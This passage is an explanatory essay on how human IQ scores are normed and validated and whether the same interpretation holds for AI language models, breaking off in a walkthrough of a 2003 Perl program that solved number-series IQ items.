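# Do human IQ tests measure the intelligence of AI systems outside the test?

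## What an IQ score means for a person

An intelligence quotient, or IQ, is a test score that ranks a person's performance on a set of mental tasks against other people's. The average score is 100, and about two in three people score between 85 and 115. Alfred Binet and Théodore Simon built the first such test in France in 1905 to identify schoolchildren who needed help, and schools, clinics, armies and employers have since adopted IQ tests. People have recently begun giving them to AI systems, especially language models, which are trained to predict text and then usually trained further to answer questions and carry out tasks. Some of these models now score above 130.

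If a person scores 136 on an IQ test, a teacher or an employer can make several reasonable guesses about things the test didn't measure. Those guesses rest on a century of measurements of people, and some of them are weaker than commonly believed. Whether any of them also apply to an AI model that scores 136, say when it drafts a contract or looks for the fault in a large program, depends on what supports them in people.

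### From raw score to IQ

Developers of an IQ test write more questions than they need and try them out. A question that everybody solves, or nobody, reveals no difference between people, so they drop it and keep a set that runs from easy to hard. They then give the finished test to a norming sample: a group of people, ideally resembling the whole population, whose results fix what each raw score is worth. In its simplest form the conversion is

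IQ = 100 + 15 × (raw score − mean) / standard deviation

where the mean and the standard deviation (a measure of how widely scores spread around the mean) come from the norming sample. Take a test of 35 questions on which the norming sample averaged 20 correct answers, with a standard deviation of 5. A person with 32 correct answers stands 12 answers, or 2.4 standard deviations, above the mean, and gets 100 + 15 × 2.4 = 136. If the norming sample had averaged 24 with a standard deviation of 4, the same 32 answers would have earned 130.

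The makers of published tests usually keep a separate table for each age group, and they convert ranks into scores that follow the bell-shaped normal curve. Half of all people score above 100. About one in 44 reach 130, which is two standard deviations above the average, and about one in 122 reach 136.

So an IQ score expresses how rare a performance is among people. The scale has no true zero, so a score of 136 does not mean 36 per cent more intelligence than a score of 100. The ranking is also less reliable near the top. A norming sample of 2,000 people contains only about 16 who reach 136, and in the first example above, one more correct answer raises the score by three points. Norms also become outdated, because raw scores rose by roughly three IQ points a decade from the early twentieth century, a trend psychologists call the Flynn effect. At that pace, a test with twenty-year-old norms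 overstates a person's score today by about six points.

### Batteries, matrix puzzles and online quizzes

The Wechsler scales, which the American psychologist David Wechsler first published in 1939, are the best-known full IQ battery. A psychologist gives one person ten or more subtests, such as defining words, repeating digits and copying patterns with blocks. The person receives an overall IQ and separate scores for narrower abilities. Psychologists combine results from individually administered batteries with other information to make diagnoses and plan teaching, as *Multidimensional Scaling of Cognitive Ability and Academic Achievement Scores* describes. They do not normally base these decisions on the overall IQ alone.

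Every question in Raven's Progressive Matrices is a grid of figures with one missing, which the test taker completes by finding the rule. Psychologists treat such puzzles as a good measure of fluid intelligence, the ability to reason about unfamiliar problems where acquired knowledge gives little help. Crystallized intelligence is the use of acquired knowledge and skill, and a vocabulary test is the obvious way to measure it. The psychologist Raymond Cattell proposed the distinction in 1941. A Wechsler battery measures both kinds of intelligence, whereas Raven's puzzles measure almost only fluid intelligence.

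Most short online tests use Raven's format. Mensa Norway, the Norwegian branch of the society for people with high IQ scores, offers a free one with 35 matrix puzzles and a 25-minute limit. Unlike in a supervised test, nobody checks who is answering, whether they have help, or whether they took the same test the day before. People also choose to take online tests, which makes them a poor norming sample unless the developer has calibrated the test against a supervised one.

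These conditions matter because of what the score is supposed to measure. *Defining intelligence* (Gignac and Szodorai, 2024) defines human intelligence as the most a person can achieve when the goal is new to them. On this account, test takers should ideally not know what type of question is coming, and all should work under the same instructions. Practice can easily remove the novelty. *When, How, and If Intelligence Testing Matters for Academic Achievement* (Frey and Niileksela, 2026) describes an experiment with figural analogies, another kind of fluid-reasoning puzzle, in which participants who received feedback on their answers outperformed a control group on a later test. The paper also notes that training on an isolated memory task can have a negligible effect on other skills. Practice may therefore raise a person's score without improving much else.

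### Why a few puzzles say something about the rest

Completing a grid of shapes has no obvious bearing on writing an essay. The connection is an empirical one: people who do well on practically any mental test tend to do well on the others, whether the task is to find synonyms, memorise digits or assemble figures from pieces. Kovacs and Conway (2019) call this pattern of all-positive correlations robust, and psychologists know it as the positive manifold. (A correlation runs from −1 to 1; at 0 one score carries no information about where the other will fall on a straight line, and at 1 it fixes the other exactly.)

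Factor analysis extracts the general factor, or g, from such a table of correlations. This is the single statistical dimension that summarises the tendency of scores on different mental tests to rise and fall together. Charles Spearman introduced the idea in 1904. A test's factor loading measures how strongly it reflects g. More complex tasks generally have higher loadings; for example, repeating a string of digits backwards loads more highly than repeating it forwards. Fluid reasoning is statistically almost indistinguishable from g. This is the argument for using matrix puzzles, which test fluid reasoning, as a stand-in for a full IQ test. If a psychologist can give only one type of test, Kovacs and Conway recommend a measure of fluid intelligence as the best guide to overall IQ.

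They would still prefer a large battery, because it shows a profile of strengths and weaknesses and its overall score depends less on which tests were included. General factors from sufficiently diverse batteries are identical. The profile matters most for people who score as high as 136, because correlations between different tests are lower among people of high overall ability than among people of low ability. A very high total therefore predicts any particular skill less well than a low total does, and one cannot safely infer the rest of the profile from a single type of puzzle.

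Researchers agree that g is a valid statistical summary, since a general factor follows mathematically when all the correlations are positive. They disagree about whether g is also a cause, a real attribute of a person that produces good performance on all the tests. The two claims are easy to confuse. If g is only a summary, "She did well on all the tests because she has high g" means little more than that she did well on all the tests, though it sounds like an explanation.

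Two rival accounts explain the positive manifold, the tendency of scores on different mental tests to correlate, without a general ability. In the process-overlap theory of Kovacs and Conway, each test draws on specific skills plus some shared control processes, such as keeping attention on the task. Weak control processes lower performance on every test, so scores move together. People with strong control processes are limited mainly by their specific skills, which would explain why the correlations are weaker among high scorers. In the mutualism model, abilities such as memory and language become correlated because they help one another grow during childhood. Van der Maas, Kan and Borsboom (2014), in *Intelligence Is What the Intelligence Test Measures. Seriously*, conclude that if mutualism is right, g, the general factor calculated from test scores, is an index like the Dow Jones average,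 which results from economic activity and does not cause it. On that view, the choice between two IQ tests is practical and depends mainly on which predicts better.

Other psychologists still think g may be real. Deary, Cox and Ritchie, replying to Kovacs and Conway, suggest that the positive manifold probably does reflect a psychological trait, even if no single thing in the brain corresponds to it. The usual statistical tests cannot easily settle the question. Kovacs and Conway cite a simulation in which researchers generated data with no single system behind all the tests, and a standard model with a strong general factor still fit the data. *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* notes that g theory has no agreed account of where g comes from. It also notes that critics of the rival idea, that scores correlate because tests draw on overlapping processes, point to very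 narrow tests with high loadings on the general factor, which should share few processes with other tests.

The disagreement about why test scores correlate matters less in everyday testing of people. A psychologist can estimate a child's vocabulary from the child's matrix score as long as the two are correlated among similar children, and they are, whatever the cause. The cause becomes important when the test taker differs from everyone in the data.

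### How well IQ predicts results at school

IQ predicts school results better than it predicts other outcomes. Frey and Niileksela cite a study by Ian Deary and colleagues that found a correlation of 0.81 between g at age 11 and general educational attainment at 16. That is among the highest correlations reported, partly because the researchers extracted g from a whole battery of tests, which removes much of the noise in single tests. A meta-analysis by Roth and colleagues, covering 240 samples and about 105,000 people, found a correlation of 0.54 with school grades after correcting for measurement error and for samples with too narrow a spread of ability. *Does Students' Level of Intelligence Moderate the Relationship Between Socio-Economic Status* cites a more recent international meta-analysis that found a correlation of about 0.44 with grades, while correlations with standardised achievement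 tests are higher, from 0.61 to 0.77.

How well an IQ test predicts school grades also depends on the type of test. *The Role of Need for Cognition and Its Interaction with Fluid Intelligence* reports that in Roth's data, tests that mix several kinds of content predicted grades best. Matrix puzzles alone can still predict grades fairly well. *Association between Non-Verbal Intelligence and Academic Performance of Schoolchildren from Taza* found that among schoolchildren in Taza, Morocco, raw scores on Raven's matrices correlated 0.57 with the general school average, but only 0.38 with mathematics. That is one sample, but the low figure for mathematics is a reason not to assume that scores on abstract puzzles must closely track performance in the most abstract subject.

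Even these correlations can change. Frey and Niileksela describe a comparison of more than 10,000 American students before and after the COVID-19 pandemic, in which the link between cognitive ability and achievement weakened, especially at lower levels of ability. The students' schooling had changed over that period, but the tests had not become worse.

### How well it predicts performance at work

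Textbooks long repeated that intelligence test scores correlate 0.51 with job performance, a figure from a 1998 review by the psychologists Frank Schmidt and John Hunter. Few people who quote it mention that it is an observed correlation of 0.28 raised by two statistical corrections. *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) traces the calculation. The 0.28 was the average correlation in studies of the General Aptitude Test Battery, a test of the US Employment Service, with performance mostly rated by supervisors. Hunter corrected first for the unreliability of these ratings, since noise in them hides part of any true relationship. He assumed a reliability of 0.60 and divided 0.28 by its square root, which gives 0.36. He then corrected for range restriction. Employers tend not to hire the weakest applicants, so the employees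 in a study differ less from one another than applicants do, and this narrower spread lowers the correlation. The second correction raised the estimate by 42 per cent, to 0.51.

Sackett and colleagues accept the correction for unreliable ratings but reject the one for range restriction. In these studies, employers had hired people by means other than the test, such as interviews, which correlate with cognitive ability at 0.50 or less. Hiring this way narrows the spread of test scores by at most a tenth, unless the employer is extremely selective. A correction as large as Hunter's would require a hiring method that correlated 0.80 or more with the test, which they find implausible. After pooling these data with two European meta-analyses, they estimate a correlation of 0.31 between test scores and job performance. They estimate a higher correlation, 0.42, for structured interviews.

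The main objection is that the extent of range restriction can be looked up. In *A response to speculations about concurrent validities in selection* (2023), Ones and Viswesvaran point out that the test battery's manual reports the spread of scores in every sample, and that Hunter compared these spreads with that of the working population. Scores varied less in the samples, whether because of hiring, resignations, promotions or people moving towards jobs that suited them. Ones and Viswesvaran recommend validity estimates that rise with the complexity of the job, from 0.39 for unskilled work to 0.74 for professional and managerial work. In *Correcting for Range Restriction in Meta-Analysis* (2023), a reply to a different group of critics, Sackett and his colleagues endorse correction wherever the necessary information about applicants exists, but hold that it is usually missing and that severe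 restriction is uncommon.

Both camps start from similar raw correlations but disagree about how much to correct them upward. *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability* (2023) pooled 153 samples from this century, with 40,740 people, and found an observed correlation of 0.16 and a corrected one of 0.22. The observed figure is well below the old 0.28, so the dispute over corrections cannot explain the whole drop. Ones and Viswesvaran, commenting on an earlier version of that work, suspect that researchers since 2000 have mostly published studies with contrary results or studies promoting new kinds of test. They may be right, but they give no count of such studies.

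The correlation between test scores and an outcome can be used to forecast the outcome for one person. If the relationship is linear and both quantities are normally distributed, someone who scores 2.4 standard deviations above the mean on the test should, on average, be 2.4 × r standard deviations above the mean on the outcome, where r is the correlation.

| Outcome and estimate | Correlation | Expected standing at IQ 136 (standard deviations above average) | Chance of being above average |
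|---|---|---|---|
| School grades, Roth and colleagues | 0.54 | 1.3 | 94% |
| Professional and managerial jobs, Ones and Viswesvaran | 0.74 | 1.8 | over 99% |
| Job performance, Schmidt and Hunter | 0.51 | 1.2 | 92% |
| Job performance, Sackett and colleagues | 0.31 | 0.7 | 78% |
| Job performance, *A Contemporary Look* | 0.22 | 0.5 | 71% |

On the two lowest estimates, a person with a test score that only one in 122 people reach is likely to be a somewhat better than average employee, but has between a one-in-five and a one-in-three chance of being below average. On the highest estimate, the person is nearly certain to be above average. Even then, their expected job performance is closer to average than their test score is.

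How well general mental ability predicts performance also depends on how performance is measured. *Rumors of general mental ability's demise are the next red herring* (Cucina and Hayes, 2023) draws on a large US Army research programme in which general mental ability correlated only 0.15 with ratings by supervisors and peers, but 0.65 with general soldiering proficiency, both after correction for range restriction. This difference seems reasonable to me if the ratings reflect what people usually do and the proficiency measure reflects what they can do.

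An IQ test measures how well a person performs when trying their hardest for about an hour, whereas a supervisor sees how that person usually performs over months. Gignac and Szodorai put the correlation between overall intelligence and typical intellectual engagement at only about 0.45.

Researchers still disagree about whether employers should use cognitive ability tests. *A critical review of the use of cognitive ability testing for selection* (Woods and Patterson, 2024) argues that in graduate and professional hiring, employers should immediately give the tests less weight and eventually replace them. *In defence of cognitive ability testing* (Kulikowski, Cucina and colleagues, 2025) argues for their continued use.

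### Validity belongs to an interpretation

The *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* (2014), a set of professional rules from the American Psychological Association (APA) and two educational bodies, defines validity as the degree to which evidence and theory support a particular interpretation of test scores for a proposed use. Under this definition, an IQ test can't be called valid in general, because the same score can support one interpretation and fail to support another. For instance, evidence that a mathematics test places pupils in the right course does not justify using it to judge teachers.

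An interpretation starts by naming a construct, the unobserved quality that the test is meant to measure, such as reasoning ability. It can then go wrong in two ways. The test may leave out important parts of the construct, as a matrix test does if someone reads it as a measure of everything the mind can do. Or something foreign to the construct may push scores up or down, such as coaching, or poor reading on a test of mathematics. The *Standards* describe five kinds of evidence that bear on whether a reading holds:

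- Test content: do the questions adequately represent what the construct covers?
- Response processes: do test takers reach their answers in the way the interpretation assumes? If a test claims to measure mathematical reasoning, it matters whether people reason or apply a memorised procedure that works only on those items.
- Internal structure: do the questions and subtests correlate in the pattern that the theory implies? The positive manifold is evidence of this kind.
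- Relations to other variables: do scores go together with other measures of the same thing, and forecast the outcomes they should? The correlations with grades and job performance belong here, and psychologists commonly call this forecasting power predictive validity.
- Consequences of testing: do the benefits that people claim for using the test come about? Harmful results count against an interpretation only if they trace back to a flaw in it, as when an employer sets a sophisticated reading test for a job that needs little reading.

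Not every interpretation needs all five kinds of evidence, but strong evidence for one part of a claim does not make up for missing evidence for another. Where many earlier studies cover similar situations, the APA *Standards* allow a test user, such as an employer, to rely on their results. The *Standards* also list what may differ between the earlier studies and the new case: how the test measures the construct, the job, the measure of success, the period, and the type of test taker. A user who interprets scores in a way the test's developer never supported has to supply the evidence for that interpretation.

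## Why the meaning of a score may not carry over to machines

A language model that scores 136 on an IQ test has done as well on it as the top one person in 122. That much follows from the norms, whoever or whatever took the test. The disagreement starts with the next step, from the score to what the model can do elsewhere. The main argument against taking that step is short:

1. A person's IQ score is informative about things the test did not ask because, among people, test scores rise and fall together with those other things.
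2. AI systems need not show the same pattern, since they acquire their abilities in a different way.
3. Therefore, anyone who reads an AI system's score as they would read a person's has to show, with evidence about AI systems, that the reading holds.

The first premise summarises the correlations with grades, job performance and other tests. The second claims only that this pattern could be missing in machines. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) gives a reason to take that possibility seriously. AI systems can specialise much further than people can, so they are more likely to excel on IQ tests without performing as well in real environments. For example, a developer can train a program on nothing but millions of matrix puzzles, while no child grows up that way. The paper also considers the reply that newer AI systems score higher, which might suggest that the tests track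 progress. Given how developers currently train models, the higher scores could instead come from training data that resembles the test.

Employers can use old studies to interpret the score of a job applicant who wasn't in them, because the applicant resembles the people studied in nearly everything that could matter, such as having a human brain and some schooling. The APA's *Standards* list the type of test taker among the things that can make earlier results inapplicable, and few changes of test taker could be larger than from a person to a program.

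### When equal scores mean equal ability

Psychologists met this problem long before computers took IQ tests, whenever they compared scores between countries, languages or generations. The condition they look for is measurement invariance: the test relates to the underlying ability in the same way in both groups. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, explain it with a standard equation for the answer to a test question:

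X = α + λξ + ε

Here X is the score and ξ is the ability, which nobody can observe directly. The factor loading λ is how many points each extra unit of ability adds. The intercept α is the expected score when ξ is zero, and ε is random noise. The same equation can describe the total score on a test.

The psychometrician William Meredith gave the general definition in 1993. A test is invariant with respect to a group g if

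F(X | ξ = y, g) = F(X | ξ = y)

for every score and every level of ability y, where F is the distribution of scores. In words: once you know someone's ability, learning which group they belong to tells you nothing more about the score they are likely to get. Two groups may still differ in average ability, and so in average score. The definition rules out only a difference between equally able members of the two groups.

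Researchers usually check for invariance by estimating the intercept α and the loading λ separately in each group and comparing them. Sometimes the loadings match but the intercepts differ. One extra unit of ability then adds the same number of points in both groups, so comparisons within each group can be sound, but equal scores from different groups no longer imply equal ability.

Suppose that in people the raw score, leaving out noise, is 20 + 5ξ, where ξ is ability and has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Raw scores in the norming sample then have a mean of 20 and a standard deviation of 5. If a person scores 30, solving 30 = 20 + 5ξ gives ξ = 2. The person's ability is two standard deviations above average, and the norms give an IQ of 130.

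Now a developer builds a puzzle solver that always scores 30, whatever its general ability. Its IQ under the norms is also 130, and a reader who applies the human equation infers that ξ = 2. But the puzzle solver would have scored 30 even if ξ were −3 or 5.

A score can just as easily understate a system's ability. A system that reasons well but misreads the figures in picture puzzles might lose ten points at every level of ability. With an ability of 2, it would score 20 instead of 30, and its IQ under the norms would be 100.

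| Test taker | Raw score | IQ if ability is average (ξ = 0) | IQ if ability is high (ξ = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 20 + 5ξ | 100 | 130 |
| Puzzle solver | 30 | 130 | 130 |
| System that misreads figures | 10 + 5ξ | 70 | 100 |

Nobody can tell from a single IQ score which of these equations produced it. To find out, a researcher has to compare the IQ scores of more than one machine with their performance on other tasks, because one machine gives only one data point, which is not enough to determine a slope.

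### A failure among people

Invariance can fail even between people from the same country a few decades apart. The Flynn effect, a rise in raw scores of three IQ points a decade, adds up to 30 points over a century. If the tests had measured the same ability in the same way throughout, the average person of a hundred years ago would have an IQ of about 70 on today's norms. Psychologists treat scores below about 70 as a possible sign of intellectual disability, and few would accept that half the population of the 1920s had an IQ that low.

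Wicherts, Dolan and colleagues (2004), in *Are intelligence tests measurement invariant over time?*, checked five intelligence tests for invariance between generations and found that it did not hold. The gains in scores therefore cannot be explained only by increases in the abilities that the tests are meant to measure. In terms of the equation, α can rise while ξ stays the same, for instance if later generations guess more readily when they are unsure of an answer.

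A test may therefore rank people born in the same year sensibly but mislead when used to compare them with their grandparents. Similarly, scores might put AI models in a useful order without placing any of them correctly relative to people. Sühr and colleagues mention a case from image recognition in which researchers rebuilt two standard test sets from new images. The accuracy of individual models changed a good deal, but their order stayed the same. Such rankings are stable only among models that learned from the same data, so this stability can't extend to comparisons with people.

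### Checks on language models

The most direct checks of invariance for language models concern personality questionnaires. Sühr and colleagues examined a statement about being inventive, which should reflect open-mindedness and little else. In a sample of 470 people, its loading on open-mindedness was 0.60, so that trait accounted for 36 per cent (0.60 squared) of the variation in answers. When they gave the questionnaire 100 times to GPT-4, a language model OpenAI released in 2023, the loading was 0.25, or about 6 per cent of the variation, and the answers reflected neuroticism almost as much, with a loading of 0.24.

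Personality factors describe how people differ from one another, but the 100 questionnaires in this result came from a single model whose answers varied by chance. A hundred questionnaires from one person might not show the five factors either. Sühr and colleagues acknowledge that treating one model as a population is disputable, but they report that invariance also failed when researchers created variety in other ways, such as telling the model to answer as different characters.

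*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) describes a similar failure in three language models, which tended to agree with both a statement and its opposite. Their answers lacked the five-factor structure found in human answers, even where a common index of consistency looked acceptable.

*CogBattery* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing reasoning than personality tests do. It compared 54 language models with human data on text versions of 13 psychological experiments. In one experiment, the n-back task, participants signal when an item matches the one a set number of steps earlier. Items that matched at the wrong distance misled the models more than control items did, as they do with people. But the models also signalled false matches on ordinary items far more often than people did, so they showed the human effect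 while making different errors.

Hou and colleagues also grouped the tasks in advance by the cognitive abilities involved. These groups predicted the models' results no more reliably than random groups of the same size. This is a reason not to apply the human division into separate abilities to machines. It is much weaker evidence against a general ability in machines, because if one factor drove performance on every task, random groups would predict results just as well as groups based on abilities.

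### No natural population of machines

Checking invariance requires deciding which machines to check. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo (2012), in *IQ tests are not for machines, yet*, think there is no good general way to decide this. Test developers can draw a sample from the human population, but a machine can have any behaviour that a computer can produce. An "average machine" therefore has no meaning until someone decides which programs to count, and whether a million copies of one program count once or a million times.

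Several psychometric tools depend on a population of test takers. Test developers call a question hard if few people solve it, but a programmer can write a program that fails the easy questions and solves the hard ones. The general factor g is derived from correlations between scores on different tasks, and these depend on who is in the sample. If the sample is a chess engine, a translation program and a calculator, each program does well at its own task and fails the others. If it is ten language models of increasing size, scores on most tasks will probably rise together, and factor studies of models have found similar patterns. So whether machines have a g may depend on which machines a researcher includes.

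Dowe and Hernández-Orallo also reject the idea that a machine is generally able if it does well on the tests with the highest loadings in people. Computers are good at arithmetic, which fits the idea because arithmetic has a relatively low loading. But simple programs could also complete number series, a task with a very high loading, and in 2003 a small Perl program beat the human average on some IQ tests. Meanwhile, software of the time struggled to read distorted letters, which people do without thinking.

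The population argument is somewhat weaker now than it was in 2012. Most people who now ask about an AI's IQ mean language models, which resemble one another far more than arbitrary programs do. But it isn't obvious how to count them. Sühr and colleagues point to a public leaderboard with about 4,500 models, many of them variants of a few originals. In *Evaluating General-Purpose AI with Psychometrics*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2023) ask whether a model is still the same "person" after further training, and whether GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 belong to one population. They tentatively suggest looking at how much a system's answers vary under different settings. Researchers could treat the answers as coming from a population if they vary as much as answers from different people, or as repeated measurements if they vary as little as one person's answers on different days.

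### What everyone can do

Dowe and Hernández-Orallo's other objection, which I think is more damaging, is that IQ tests barely measure abilities that nearly everyone has, such as remembering this morning's conversation or noticing that a plan has stopped working. Test developers leave these abilities out because they drop questions that everybody solves. An employer can take them for granted in a person with an IQ of 130, but not in an AI system with the same score.

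Psychologists do test some of these abilities in small children, people with intellectual disabilities and animals, but even those tests assume a good deal about who is taking them. The online reference entry *general intelligence* distinguishes g from the broad capability that lets humans learn so much more than chimpanzees. An IQ test ranks people who nearly all have that capability, so there is little reason to test them for it.

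An analogy from online debate about AI illustrates this with a "football quotient", or FQ, which adds up a player's ratings for dribbling, shooting and other skills. The FQ hides differences between players, such as between a tall one who heads the ball well and a fast one who can't defend. But it is still a decent guide to overall skill, and would probably even help predict how well people play basketball.

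If the FQ also had a written section, adults' scores on it would probably correlate with their scores on the physical section, because people who play football learn the rules. A language model might reach the 99th percentile on the written section but could not play at all. A trained monkey would fail the written section but might do passably on the physical one.

AI systems also differ from people in less visible ways than lacking a body. Most people have working sight, long-term memory, language and some ability to pursue a goal, and these shared capacities are a large part of the proposed explanation for why human abilities go together. AI developers can include or omit each one separately. GPT-4 could pass a bar exam in 2023, but it lacked the lasting memory needed to represent a client over several meetings. Developers have since given many models some form of memory, but they had to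 add it separately, and no exam score had shown that it was missing.

### Computing power as a substitute for g

The football analogy is a reply to people who regard intelligence as one fairly general thing, in machines as in humans. They point out that scores on the mathematical and verbal sections of the SAT, an American university entrance test, correlate at 0.72. They also cite the computer scientist Rich Sutton's "bitter lesson" that general methods that exploit more computing power have repeatedly beaten systems built on researchers' own knowledge. If more computing power improves a model's translation, programming and mathematics together, it seems natural to call the model more intelligent.

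The critics answer that both SAT sections are written tests that draw on language and reasoning. A high correlation between such similar tests is weak evidence about something as different as playing the game.

Those who think the meaning does carry over can reply that, although machines may have no g of the human kind, the computing power and data behind a model could do for AI what g does for people. Most of the progress in AI over the past two decades arguably came from increases in both. A sufficiently capable model might also make up for abilities it lacks, for example by writing the software for a robot that plays football.

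I find this plausible for models that were built in similar ways and differ mainly in scale. For these models, a score on matrix puzzles could be a rough gauge of scale, and so of much else that depends on scale. It is less plausible where developers train for particular tests. Sühr and colleagues give the example of MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge with 1,763 questions on law and only 303 on chemistry. Extra training on legal questions could raise a model's average, but it would be absurd to say that its general intelligence had risen. They accept that correlations between AI tests may largely reflect the computing power used in training, and leave open whether that is the same thing as intelligence. Even a perfect gauge of computing power would not show how a model compares with people, whose scores have a different cause.

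### The case for testing machines like people

Some researchers have supported giving IQ tests to machines. In 2011 IBM's program Watson beat two champions of the television quiz *Jeopardy!*. In response, Detterman (2011), in *A challenge to Watson*, offered on behalf of researchers who study human intelligence to construct a unique battery of tests that would give a computer an actual IQ score. The challenge had two levels. At the first, programmers could supply data and add methods for organising it afterwards. At the second, they would have to supply all the algorithms before the data, and the program would have to organise the information itself, as people do.

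The second level is a serious answer to the puzzle solver, because a program that always scores 30 on one kind of puzzle would get little help from that skill on a battery of unfamiliar kinds. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo agree that IQ tests measure machines better than single feats such as chess or quiz shows, but they doubt that examiners could choose the battery fairly. If examiners kept picking tasks that people can do and current programs can't, they would end up with an elaborate CAPTCHA, the distorted-letter check websites use to keep out automated visitors. Such a test separates people from today's machines without measuring the intelligence of either, and examiners would have to replace it whenever machines improved.

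In *Psychometric artificial intelligence*, Bringsjord (2011) goes further than Detterman and makes the tests a goal for AI research. The idea goes back to 1973, when Allen Newell, one of the founders of AI, suggested that researchers build a single program able to take a standard intelligence test such as the Wechsler. On Bringsjord's first definition, a machine is intelligent if and only if it does extremely well on every intelligence test that psychologists have validated. On his broader version, it must perform at least solidly on tests of every mental ability, including artistic creativity and mechanical skill.

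An older objection to IQ tests for machines was that programmers would have to prepare a machine for each task. Bringsjord replies that the objection applies only to narrow tests. The Wechsler includes questions in ordinary conversation, such as why car tyres are made of rubber, and nobody can prepare a program for all of them one by one.

This standard is far stricter than a high IQ. A model can have a high average score even if it fails completely on one kind of task, but it can't meet Bringsjord's definition with any such failure. A model that scored 136 on 35 matrix puzzles has met very little of the standard. Even a machine that passed all the established tests might lack something that every person has, because psychologists developed those tests for people.

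A machine might also do badly on such tests and still be intelligent. Besold, Hernández-Orallo and Schmid (2015), in *Can machine intelligence be measured in the same way as human intelligence?*, see serious reasons to doubt both that passing is enough to show intelligence and that an intelligent system would have to pass. Many tests ask for the "natural" continuation of a series and give no feedback, which favours test takers who share human ideas of what is natural. Fast reactions are associated with higher intelligence in people but are little evidence of it in a machine. As Wang and colleagues note, small language models usually run faster than large ones without being more intelligent, so a test that rewarded speed could rank them in the wrong order. It is also unclear what an extreme score, such as an IQ of 20 or 524, would mean for a machine. Besold and colleagues still think human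 tests are useful in AI research if researchers interpret the results cautiously.

Wang and colleagues want to keep the methods of psychometrics but drop the assumption that human tests will work unchanged on AI. They argue that nobody can list all the uses of general-purpose AI in advance, so testing it task by task will always leave gaps. Psychometrics instead tries to measure a few constructs that underlie many tasks, such as spatial reasoning, and to predict performance from those. Under their proposal, researchers would first identify the constructs that explain AI performance, then write questions to measure them, and finally check that the scores are stable and predict something of interest.

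They also suggest that a system with excellent clinical reasoning, communication and problem-solving would predictably make a good medical assistant, even in kinds of practice that don't exist yet. That seems too confident to me, because they assume that these constructs are coherent in machines and carry over to new work, which the final check is supposed to establish.

To compare AI systems with people, Wang and colleagues recommend differential item functioning, a technique that checks whether humans and AI systems with the same estimated ability are equally likely to answer a given question correctly. It works well for finding a few odd questions in an otherwise fair test. But the estimate of ability usually comes from the other questions on the same test. If a model has an equal advantage on all 35 matrix puzzles, the check will miss it because no single puzzle will stand out.

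*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) makes perhaps the most workable case for comparing AI systems with people. It proposes that evaluators give both the same broad set of tasks and report a profile of strengths and weaknesses. The set should include tasks that are easy for people and hard for AI systems, which partly answers the objection about shared abilities. Evaluators would compare the machine's results with human results on each task, without needing to convert them into an IQ.

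### Wrong, or only unproven?

Sühr and colleagues say that reading a machine's score on a human test as a measure of the same trait is an ontological error, meaning a mistake about what exists. They compare it to putting a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm. The monitor may display a number, but the arm has no pulse, so a reading of 0 would not mean that it had died.

The comparison assumes the point in dispute. We know that a robot arm has no heart, but we don't know that a language model has nothing corresponding to reasoning ability. Sühr and colleagues concede that nobody can prove language models lack personality, and that researchers can only investigate whether the human model of personality fits the models' answers. Their more careful conclusion is that the human reading is unwarranted unless someone validates the test and the construct again for language models. That leaves the scores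 unproven as measures of intelligence, but not necessarily wrong. The puzzle solver's IQ of 130 was misleading because the example fixed its equation in advance. A real model's equation is unknown and could be close to the human one.

Whether the stronger charge could be true depends partly on what intelligence is. *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard, 2025) describes two opposing views. Realists think intelligence is a single capacity that can be meaningfully compared across any two systems, whatever they are made of. Pluralists think there are many capacities, each tied to a kind of agent and its surroundings, and that ranking different kinds of agent on one scale is a category error. Desert ants, for example, find their way home by keeping track of distance and direction. This works on featureless ground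 but would fail badly in a forest, so pluralists see no point in asking how good ants are at navigation in general.

A consistent pluralist can therefore call a machine IQ an ontological error without needing any data. But if every strategy that succeeds in its own surroundings counts as intelligent, the word no longer distinguishes much. And when a person and a language model both draft a contract for the same client, we can compare the two contracts without a theory of intelligence.

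Test scores can also predict performance without measuring a real underlying ability. Some psychologists regard g in people as a mere index, and employers can still use it to predict job performance. Scores could likewise predict how well AI models work even if the models lack the human ability, as long as models with higher scores do better work. A model could also have that ability and still do worse work than its score suggests, because it lacks something the test doesn't cover. Sühr and colleagues see little reason to expect machine scores to predict as well as human ones unless researchers establish invariance. They may well be right, but this is a claim about correlations, which researchers can check by comparing models' test scores with the quality of their work.

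## Narrow programs that pass intelligence tests

Since the 1960s, people have been building real systems like the hypothetical puzzle solver with an IQ of 130 and no particular ability elsewhere. Their limits are easy to establish because anyone can read the code or look up what the system learned from. Even one program that reached the human average on an IQ test and could do nothing else would show that an average score does not require general ability.

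### A student project with a near-average IQ

The clearest example is a program that Pritika Sanghi wrote for a third-year undergraduate project at Monash University in Australia, in about a quarter of a semester's working time. Sanghi and Dowe (2003) describe it in *A computer program capable of passing I.Q. tests*. It had about 960 lines of Perl, many of which only read the question and printed the answer, and a list of 25,143 words.

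Sanghi and Dowe found that published IQ tests repeat the same few types of question. The program handled two of them. One was a series of numbers or letters with the next item missing. (The later account by Dowe and Hernández-Orallo adds series with a gap in the middle, which the 2003 paper lists as still to do.) The other asked for letters that complete several words at once. Given "ma", "fa" and "chara", for example, the program searched its word list for an ending that fitted all three, which is "de". It had no method for number grids, pictures, compass directions, comparisons, codes or odd-one-out questions. When one of these questions offered n possible answers, Sanghi and Dowe gave the program 1/n of a point, the average score for a blind guess.

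Take the series 3, 5, 9, 17, 33, which belongs to one of the families the program covered. With the arithmetic written out, and the checks in one possible order, the method goes like this:

1. Identify the question. A word such as "insert" or "which", together with a word such as "number" or "series" and a row of digits, marks a number series.
2. Try a constant difference. 5 − 3 = 2 but 9 − 5 = 4, so this fails.
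3. Try a constant ratio. 5/3 is about 1.67 and 9/5 is 1.8, so this fails too.
4. Try adding the two previous numbers, as in the Fibonacci series. 3 + 5 = 8, and the series has 9.
5. Try multiplying by a fixed number a and adding a fixed number b. The first three terms give 3a + b = 5 and 5a + b = 9. Subtracting the first equation from the second gives 2a = 4, so a = 2 and b = −1.
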